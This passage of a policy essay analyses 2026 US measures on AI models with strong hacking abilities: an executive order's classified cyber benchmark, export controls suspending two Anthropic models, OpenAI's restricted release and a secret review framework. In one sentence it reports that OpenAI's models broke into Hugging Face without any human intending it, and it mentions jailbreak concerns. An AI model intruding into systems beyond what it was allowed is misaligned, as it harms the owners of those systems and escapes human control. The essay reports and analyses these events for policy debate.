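That definition came on 2 June 2026. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* traces the process to April, when Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* reports that an earlier draft, which the White House dropped in May, would have required 90 days of testing. The order that Trump signed made the review voluntary.

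Section 3 of the White House's text of the order gave agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines after consulting other officials. Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model still under development is covered;
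- give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model;
- help the government choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days therefore come before the first release to trusted partners, which may happen well before the public launch. Partners get early access because a model good at finding software flaws helps whoever has it first. The order also directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks obtain cyber defence tools, including covered models where appropriate.

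This definition avoids several of the weaknesses in Order 14110. It has no minimum model size, so it covers small models that hack well and won't become obsolete as training gets more efficient. But it is based only on cyber capability, whereas Order 14110 also mentioned biological weapons and loss of human control. It would not cover a model that could help somebody make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, and it would almost certainly not cover System A, the predatory sales chatbot.

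Section 4 instead targets conduct. It directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into or damage computers, or to commit further crimes during such a break-in. It cites existing laws on identity fraud, computer crime and wire fraud, and creates no new offence. Someone who commits these crimes with a small model is as guilty as someone who uses Mythos, and releasing a model is not a crime, however capable it is. The order thus uses capability to decide which models the government wants to see early, and unlawful acts to decide whom to punish.

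Neither Section 3 nor Section 4 fits a case with no human culprit well. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the intrusion resembled the conduct in Section 4. However, the main federal computer crime law punishes people who knowingly or intentionally access a computer without authorisation, and it would be hard to show that anybody at OpenAI intended the break-in. Section 3 might have given the government an earlier look at the model, but only if OpenAI had voluntarily shared it.

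### Two models restricted by name

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and the restriction covered even the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply, according to the *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026), a court filing by Protect Democracy, which has sued over the secrecy of the government's rules. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from Americans that quickly, so it switched off both models for everyone.

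The administration and Anthropic gave different accounts of what led to the directive. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised concerns about jailbreaking (getting round a model's safeguards). The administration thought Anthropic had not responded seriously, and Lawrence (2026), in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, quotes an official accusing the company of "recklessness". Anthropic replied that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow technique, essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. After reviewing a report that it believed was the basis for the directive, Anthropic said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same work.

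Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem. But if it was right about GPT-5.5, the restriction was under-inclusive, because the government removed two products and left on sale a competitor that was equally capable at that task. If the administration's account was right, the decision depended partly on how the company had behaved, which no one could learn by testing the model.

The letter used none of the four kinds of definition. It restricted two products by name and set no threshold that Anthropic or anyone else could apply to the next model. Naming a product helps in an emergency because nobody can dispute which model is Fable 5, and the government need not wait for a benchmark. However, other developers can't tell from a name what they have to avoid. Two weeks later, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody knew the requirements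 for releasing such a model, seemingly including the administration.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security notes that the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. Applying one to an AI model was new. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

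The second ground depends on the user's purpose and country, but the letter required a licence for every foreign national, whatever their purpose or country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for using that worry to justify a worldwide requirement.

The harder problem was whether anything had been exported. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets an answer, while the model stays on a server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export controls, unless the provider also transferred technology or source code. Congress was considering a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought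 it lacked that power.

The government could answer that access to a model lets foreigners copy some of its abilities through distillation. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this answer is weak. The rules on sharing technology with foreigners inside the United States cover source code, which people write, but not object code, which computers run. They exclude object code even though an engineer can, with difficulty, work backwards from it to something like the source code. The essay argues that there is no good reason to treat distillation differently.

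Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the directive exceeded the government's powers. Members of Congress had already written to the department to ask what criteria would govern a licence, who would decide whether to restore access, and whether the department would make a general rule through the public process that the statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). In July the head of the bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the restrictions and that the law didn't require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

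On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff, but Fable 5 stayed restricted. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic committed in return to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. None of these commitments required Anthropic to make the models less capable. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

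The early end made it less likely that a court would decide whether using a model counts as an export. The government therefore kept a power that its critics had good reason to doubt, and other developers had seen how quickly the government could use that power.

### OpenAI's limited release

OpenAI received no such letter. On 26 June it released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners, whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that the company did so at the government's request and did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer networks. No official published a legal basis for the request, though the government may not need one if the company accepts.

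OpenAI's own tests show that a capability threshold explained little of the decision. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the models, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some components of an attack. Under the conditions tested, it did not produce a complete working attack on its own, so OpenAI judged it below the "critical" cyber threshold in its safety policy. The company added that benchmark thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. That is a sensible reason for caution, but it would apply to almost any capable model.

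According to the Center for American Progress, Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. By then the government had influenced the release of leading models from two companies, although the agencies had not finished the framework that the June order called for.

### A framework that few people have read

Officials completed the framework by the deadline at the start of August. On 4 August they went through it with selected companies at the White House. They told the companies they did not plan to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites several people briefed on the meetings, who said a covered model had to be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework reportedly doesn't clearly define the last two conditions.

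If those accounts are right, the definition now excludes open models, which anyone can download. The June order didn't mention this exclusion, and its benchmark applies to any model's hacking skills. The framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, points out that this excludes the Chinese models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI that worry Washington most. A voluntary American review would have had little influence over those companies, but for American developers the exclusion is hard to justify by risk. Nobody can recall an open model, whereas a company can switch off a closed one, as Anthropic did, so a review before release would matter more for open models.

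Some open developers saw a drawback in being left out, telling Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. The reported terms are also demanding for participating companies. During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it, and employees have limited access. Officials asked for versions as close as possible to the finished product. This makes the test results more relevant to the public, but the developer may have used the model internally for months before the government sees it.

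### Whether a secret threshold is a licence

Critics with very different politics have said the arrangement amounts to a licensing system. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June restrictions served as a threat to every other developer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026).

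The review is not formally a licence. A licence permits something that would otherwise be illegal, and no law forbids a company to release a covered frontier model without a review. Section 3 also states that it authorises no mandatory licence. The Center for American Progress says the restrictions on Anthropic starkly contradict that sentence. But the sentence limits only Section 3, and the order elsewhere preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The Commerce Department claimed to be using one of those powers.

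In practice, the critics have a good case. A company that skips the voluntary review knows that Commerce took another company's products off the market with ninety minutes' notice. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a release plan it disliked. This suggests but doesn't prove that the threat worked, since OpenAI may have had other reasons, such as wanting to help shape the framework. The government also isn't publicly known to have punished any company for refusing the review. The pressure comes from combining a voluntary threshold with an export power that has no published threshold, and publishing the benchmark alone would not remove that pressure.

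Although the benchmark is secret, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that everyone else must trust the White House and the companies, because outside researchers can't examine who the evaluators are or whether their assumptions are sound. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism in the choice of trusted partners, and gives the hypothetical example of a president who lets one political party's national committee use a powerful model early, before an election, but not the other's. It also notes that the Defense Department has been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge why the government acted against the company in June.

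Many of these critics would accept some government power to stop a release, and mainly object to one with no published conditions. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to create a temporary power, with mandatory disclosure and court review. In its June statement, Anthropic likewise accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

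### The government's case for secrecy

The administration has said little in its own defence. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) quotes an unnamed official as saying that documents being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". TechRadar reports a somewhat fuller argument, that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to be secret.

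Those parts might include the test questions. Developers can't train a model on questions they haven't seen, and publishing the questions might also reveal which weaknesses in American networks the NSA worries about. A columnist for Semafor adds that early access gives the government a head start in attacking and defending computer systems, which any government would want to keep private. On this view, the framework is more a way for the government to learn what is coming than a safety test, and the columnist doubts that anyone can yet certify a model as safe.

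These are good reasons to hide the questions, and perhaps the passing score. They don't explain why the public can't know whether open models are covered, how a company becomes a trusted partner or what happens if reviewers find a problem. Protect Democracy similarly notes that the order classifies the benchmarking process but not the voluntary framework. The columnist's argument also doesn't answer the critics' main concern, because a programme meant only to inform the government would not need to influence when companies release their models.

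Pressure to publish the framework grew in September. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the largest companies. Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies on 1 September for the text, its legal basis and the names of participating companies. The first release contained 132 pages, nearly all of them redacted, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covers.

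The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes keeping the benchmark classified but having outside experts check it. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. Government-funded research centres that already have secure facilities and cleared staff, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, would do the checking. They don't depend on money from AI developers, so they would have no stake in whether a model is covered. The national standards agency, NIST, would publish the criteria for trusted partners. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, and the public would still not see the threshold.
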